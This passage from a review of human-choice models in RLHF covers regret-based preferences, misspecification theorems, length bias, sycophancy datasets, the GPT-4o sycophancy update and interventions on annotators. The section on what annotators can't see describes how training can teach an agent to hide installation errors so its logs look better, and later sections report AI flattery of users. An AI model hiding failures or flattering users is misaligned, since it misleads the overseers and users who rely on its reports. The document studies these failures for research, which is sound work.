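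They also gathered human preferences in a simple delivery game. Regret predicted these preferences better than partial return did, and assuming regret also led to better learned policies. But the regret model has a weakness too, because it assumes that people recognise good decisions when they see them, which is less likely in fields where the annotator isn't an expert. The two models make the same predictions for a single chatbot answer judged as one complete step, so the choice between them matters mainly for agents and long conversations.

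### How wrong the human model can be

No model of human behaviour is exactly right, so it matters whether small errors in the model cause only small errors in the conclusions. Researchers have mostly studied this in inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from a person's actions instead of from stated preferences. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) introduced a general framework for cases where an analyst assumes one model but the person follows another. The assumption counts as robust if the inferred reward ranks policies as the true reward does, or at least identifies the same best policies.

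Assuming the wrong β, for example, is harmless by this test if the real β is the same for every choice. The error multiplies all the inferred rewards by the same factor, so the order of policies stays the same. A wrong scale still matters in RLHF, where engineers weigh the rewards against the penalty for moving away from the starting model.

In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) prove a theorem about choices from a continuous range, such as how hard to press a pedal. For any set of observed actions, there is a possible person who behaves almost exactly as the analyst assumes but whose true goal is far from the inferred one. The squared distance between the two goals is more than half the largest possible. Hong and colleagues construct this person by adding a strong, unexplained attraction to precisely the actions in the dataset.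 The attraction covers so narrow a range that it barely changes the person's overall behaviour. Real people are unlikely to have biases that match a particular dataset in this way.

The good news applies if choices respond smoothly to goals in a sense called strong log-concavity. Roughly, once an option has become less attractive as a goal gets stronger, it can't become more attractive again as the goal gets stronger still. Then

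expected squared error in the inferred goal ≤ (2/c) × average error of the human model

where c measures how strongly the condition holds, and the error of the human model is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between real and assumed behaviour. Halving the model's error halves the limit. Hong and colleagues give a simple navigation problem that breaks the condition, so analysts can't take it for granted.

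They then looked at more ordinary errors. In one simulation, people crossing a grid slipped 30% of the time but believed they slipped less often. In another test, ten real people steered a spacecraft towards a landing pad, and many crashed because they didn't allow properly for gravity. In both, the inferred goal got steadily closer to the truth as the assumed human model got closer to people's actual behaviour. This is encouraging, but each test had only one unknown number to infer, such as the position of the landing pad, and an annotator's reasons for liking an answer are harder to reduce to one number.

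Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, object to measuring error by the distance between rewards, because two tiny rewards with opposite signs are close together but rank every pair of policies in opposite orders. Using a measure based on the order of policies, they prove that Boltzmann rationality and every other continuous human model can fail badly when real behaviour differs from the assumption by an arbitrarily small amount. For example, someone who prefers A to B by 0.02 chooses A 50.5% of the time, and someone who prefers B by 0.02 chooses A 49.5% of the time, so an error of one percentage point is enough to reverse the inferred preference.

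Getting a near tie wrong may do little harm, but Skalse and Abate's result about patience doesn't depend on near ties. Someone who values a reward 1% less for each step of delay is indifferent to gaining 990 points now and losing 1,000 at the next step. An analyst who assumes 2% would infer from that indifference that the gain is worth only 980. An AI trained on the analyst's figures but using the person's 1% rate would count the exchange as a loss of 10 points and avoid it. If all the sums were a thousand times larger, the error would be 10,000. Skalse and Abate prove that however small the difference between the two discount rates, some true reward leads to an inferred reward that is nearly unrelated to it. The same holds for small errors about what the person believes their actions will lead to.

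These theorems show that a guarantee is impossible without further assumptions, and Hong and colleagues' experiments show what happened with a few plausible biases. A developer can't use the theorems, the experiments or a good fit to determine how large the error is for a particular dataset. According to *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), estimated rewards can be wrong even when the model reproduces behaviour perfectly. Observing the same person in two sufficiently different environments can remove some of the ambiguity about their rewards, if the person chooses in the way the analyst assumes.

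### What annotators can't see

Annotators judge an AI agent by what they see, but much of its work is hidden from them. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) replaces the usual model of human choice with one in which people see only part of what happened, form a belief about the rest, and choose based on the value they expect. Under this model, standard training teaches the AI to make its work look good to people with those beliefs.

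In one example, an agent has to install the package NumPy, and its log records only errors. The log is empty whether the agent installs the package successfully or skips the installation. Annotators comparing the logs therefore can't prefer one outcome to the other, and both get the same score.

In another example, an agent installing software can send error messages to a place where the user won't see them. Suppose the installation works half the time. A success is worth 4 points, a visible failure −4, a hidden failure −5, and not trying 0. When the log is empty, annotators think there is a 20% chance that the agent hid a failure and an 80% chance that it never tried, so they give an empty log an expected value of −1.

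| What the agent does | Real average value | How it looks to annotators |
|---|---|---|
| Tries, and shows any error | 0 | 0 |
| Tries, and hides any error | −0.5 | 1.5 |
| Doesn't try | 0 | −1 |

Training on these annotators' choices would teach the agent to hide errors. Hiding would be rewarded unless the annotators believed that an empty log means a hidden failure at least 80% of the time. Nobody in this example misclicks or has inconsistent preferences, and more labels would only teach the agent to hide errors more reliably.

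Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation, in which the AI looks better than it should because people overestimate its work more. The opposite problem is overjustification, in which the AI tries to prove its worth with effort that would be better spent on the task. For example, if annotators are too suspicious of empty logs, the agent learns to print long reports that the annotators would rather not read. When what happened fully determines what people see, any policy that is best according to the labels but not in reality must show at least one of these problems, compared with a truly best policy that the labels undervalue. DPO has the same problems because it learns from the same choices.

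Modelling annotators' beliefs correctly helps, but it isn't always enough to determine what they value. In the example with hidden errors, a successful installation looks the same whether or not the agent was set to hide a failure. If annotators who see a success think the two cases equally likely, their choices reveal only the average value of the two. An average of 4 could mean that both cases are worth 4, or that a success is worth −92 without hiding switched on and 100 with it. In four simulated settings, standard RLHF never found the best policy. A version given the annotators' beliefs found it in three, though Lang and colleagues attribute one of those results to luck.

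When this ambiguity doesn't arise, small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred values. But someone still has to find out what annotators believe about events they didn't see, and those beliefs differ between people. Showing annotators the full log, or having a second AI check it, may be easier than modelling those beliefs.

### Length and style

Some visible features of an answer, of which length is the best known, affect labels for reasons that the labels don't record. Suppose that long answers beat short ones 60% of the time when their content is equally good, and that a particular long answer beats a short one 55% of the time. An analyst who considers the effect of length a bias subtracts it in log-odds (0.20 − 0.41 = −0.20) and concludes that the short answer is better, by 55 to 45. An analyst who thinks that people like the extra explanation makes no correction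 and ranks the long answer first. The two analysts have the same data and the same estimate of the effect of length, but their disagreement can decide the result of an experiment, as it did when Zhang and colleagues compared policies trained with and without Bradley–Terry.

In *SEAL*, Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025) measured how much other features affected a reward model's scores. They used GPT-4 Turbo to mark 19 features in the 160,800 pairs of HH-RLHF, then estimated how much each feature added to the score with the others held constant. Harmless texts scored 2.09 points higher than harmful ones. Eloquent texts scored 0.81 points higher than plain ones, a gap about two-fifths as large. Before training on this dataset, the same kind of model had given eloquence 1.40 points and penalized harmlessness by 0.85, so training on these human labels seems to have weakened the reward for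 eloquence.

After this training, the model still disagreed with the human label on 26% of pairs. On pairs where the model had disagreed both before and after, GPT-4 Turbo agreed with the label only 34% of the time, compared with 86% where the model had agreed both times. Revel and colleagues suspect that many of the disputed labels are noisy or ambiguous. The AI systems might also share a bias that the annotators didn't have, which their agreement with each other can't rule out.

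### Agreement with the user

Sycophancy is the tendency of an AI to side with its user when it shouldn't. One explanation is that the labels cause it, because people like to hear that they are right and so choose answers that agree with them. *From Observation to Intervention* (2026) links this to confirmation bias, and criticises standard training for treating the user as an all-knowing judge even though people may hold false beliefs.

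*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta, measured how strong the effect is in three human datasets. An AI grader placed answers on a seven-point scale from strong challenge to explicit agreement. It also judged whether the user's claim was valid, because agreeing with a correct claim isn't sycophantic. Its judgments matched those of human experts 92% and 93% of the time in two checks.

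| Dataset | Preferred answer agrees more | Equal | Preferred answer agrees less | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | 10.6 points |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | 8.6 points |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | 1.5 points |

When one answer was more agreeable than the other, it won about 59% of the time in the first two datasets and 52% in the third. This preference was weak, and much of it was for agreement with true claims. For valid factual claims, the difference was over 14 points in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena.

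The datasets differed most on invalid claims about moral or personal matters. The difference was 23.4 points in favour of agreement in Chatbot Arena, 3.4 points in favour in HH-RLHF, and 2.3 points against in Community Alignment. Arena's voters are ordinary users, HH-RLHF's annotators were paid workers imagining themselves as the user, and Community Alignment's were recruited in five countries for a study of differences in values. The conversations also differ, so the comparison doesn't show which of these differences matters, but it makes it hard to claim that people in general want to be flattered.

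A weak preference can still have a large effect on a policy. A reward model might learn the 59% preference as a score gap of 0.35. All else equal, a policy that agreed with users half the time before training would then agree 59% of the time after training with τ = 1, and 97% of the time with τ = 0.1. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) studies this kind of amplification, including when a system generates several answers and keeps the highest-scoring one.

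Removing agreeable answers from the preferred side of a dataset may not be enough to prevent sycophancy. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that a model learned sycophancy through DPO even though preferred and rejected answers agreed with users almost equally. The preferred answers agreed slightly less, by 0.010 on average, and inspecting individual labels would not have revealed the problem. Other models had written both kinds of answer, and the researchers suspect that faint traces of those models' habits ran through many of the pairs.

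Sycophancy can also arise without human labels. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small Llama model with AI judges whose rubrics either stressed or played down values such as empathy and social harmony. Stressing them raised inappropriate agreement by 2.95 percentage points. They had picked 20 values that seemed likely to have this effect, whereas randomly chosen values raised inappropriate agreement in some cases and lowered it in others. In a separate test of 14 models, placing a matching profile of the user just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by 6.97 points without any training.

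### The GPT-4o update

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company said the update flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Its early assessment was that this and several other changes had each looked helpful alone, but together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It noted that user feedback can favour agreeable answers. The standard tests and trials with a small share of users had gone well. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy, and it released the model.

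This is the company's own account, and it doesn't separate the effect of the thumbs ratings from the effects of the other changes. If the account is right, the ratings accurately recorded what users liked at that moment, and the mistake was the human model's assumption that an answer users approved of had served them well. Trials that also relied on users' reactions depended on the same assumption, so they couldn't reveal the mistake.

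### Making people fit the model

Developers can try to get people to choose the way an existing preference model assumes, instead of looking for a better model of how people choose. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (latest version 2026), Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues used a delivery game to test three ways of doing this. Participants first learned how the game awards points, so the researchers knew the true reward. The participants then compared pairs of routes.

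In the first experiment, the screen showed each route's partial return or regret. In the second, participants learned to calculate one of these and practised using it to choose. The third changed only the question. The control group read "Which path do you prefer?", the partial return group read "Which path has better immediate outcomes?", and the regret group read "Which path reflects better decision-making?"

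| Intervention | Target model | People (intervention/control) | Did choices move towards the model? | Did the learned reward improve? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Show the figures | Partial return | 39/42 | Yes | Yes |
| Show the figures | Regret | 43/42 | Yes | Yes |
| Train people | Partial return | 10/10 | Yes | No, it got worse |
| Train people | Regret | 10/10 | Yes | Yes |
| Train in one game, test in another | Partial return | 10/10 | Yes | Yes |
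| Train in one game, test in another | Regret | 10/10 | No clear change | Yes |
| Change the question | Partial return | 9/9 | Yes, slightly | Yes |
| Change the question | Regret | 9/9 | Slightly, could be chance | Yes |

Showing people the figures had a clear effect, but developers can't do this in practice because they would need to know the reward they are trying to learn. Training is practical and also had a clear effect within the same game. Rewording the question takes almost no effort but had a much smaller effect. In a version of the game with random teleports, one question designed to make people judge by expected results instead moved their choices significantly towards regret.

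A closer fit between people's choices and the preference model can produce a worse reward. When people were trained to follow the partial return model, their choices matched it more closely, but the reward learned from them performed poorly. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to the missing constant described earlier, which leaves it unclear whether each extra step is good or bad. An appendix to the 2025 version reports that adding artificial comparisons to help settle the constant improved the results.

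Regret training may have failed to carry over to a second game because calculating regret is tiring. Participants trained in it reported more trouble focusing. The training also had less room to improve the fit, since the untrained group's choices already matched the regret model more closely than the choices of people trained in partial return matched the partial return model.

The groups were small, and everyone had learned the game's correct answer. The researchers aim to change how people express their goals without changing the goals. The main worry is that such interventions may change the goals too, which is hard to test in a game like this. The researchers could check the learned reward against the game's known points, but there is no such check for a preference between two poems. If a developer tells annotators to ignore length, the effect of length in the labels will shrink whether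 it was a bias or a real wish for detail. The model will then fit better, but the fit is no longer evidence that the model describes what people want.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues favour treating labels as survey answers, and accept that how people are asked always has some influence. They cite studies in which annotators who knew they were training an AI overrode their own judgments to teach it norms they thought it should have. Even an ordinary question such as "Which do you prefer?" isn't neutral, because people must decide for themselves whether to report their taste, their view of quality or what they think an AI ought to do. If the question is stated precisely, the analyst at least knows which judgment the labels are meant to record.

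### Are preferences the right target?

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that people's preferences would be the wrong thing to train an AI on, even if we knew them perfectly. People form preferences from values and reasons, and a ranking of options leaves most of those out. Some values may not be comparable on a single scale. The paper proposes instead that an AI should meet standards suited to its role, such as general assistant, and that the people it affects should negotiate and agree on those standards.

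The GPT-4o case supports part of this. A user with a bad business plan may prefer praise, even after some thought, but a good adviser would point out the problem. A developer who aims for honest advice can apply that standard directly, whereas one who aims to satisfy preferences has to explain why this preference doesn't count.

Under this proposal, developers would still need a way to settle disputes, because people disagree about standards as they do about answers. The people negotiating may not represent everyone affected. Most standards also need interpretation. "Be helpful", for example, doesn't determine whether a nervous patient should get the full list of side effects.

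Preferences are easier to defend as evidence than as a target. People's choices still have value as evidence despite Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, because modest assumptions can rule out a great deal. Suppose one theory is that a group of annotators rewards correctness, and another is that it rewards length. The annotators compare short correct answers with long wrong ones, and each theory gives a 75% probability to the choice it predicts. If 8 of 10 independent labels favour the short answers, the odds in favour of the first theory rise by a factor of 3^(8−2), or 729.

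If the long answers had won, the result would have been less clear, because the annotators might have wanted correct answers but missed the errors. A developer could then show a second group the same pairs with the errors marked. If the long answers' share of choices fell from 80% to 20%, most of their appeal would have come from mistaken beliefs. That conclusion assumes that choices made with better information are closer to what people want, a normative assumption most people would accept. If the share stayed at 80%, it would seem more likely that the annotators valued length or style, and the developer would have to decide whether an assistant should provide it.

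Comparisons remain useful even to a developer who adopts Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' approach. Someone still has to judge whether answers meet the agreed standard, and people often find it easier to say which of two answers meets it better than to give each a score. The labels would then be evidence about how people apply the standard, but careless annotators, hidden failures and misleading style would still cause problems.
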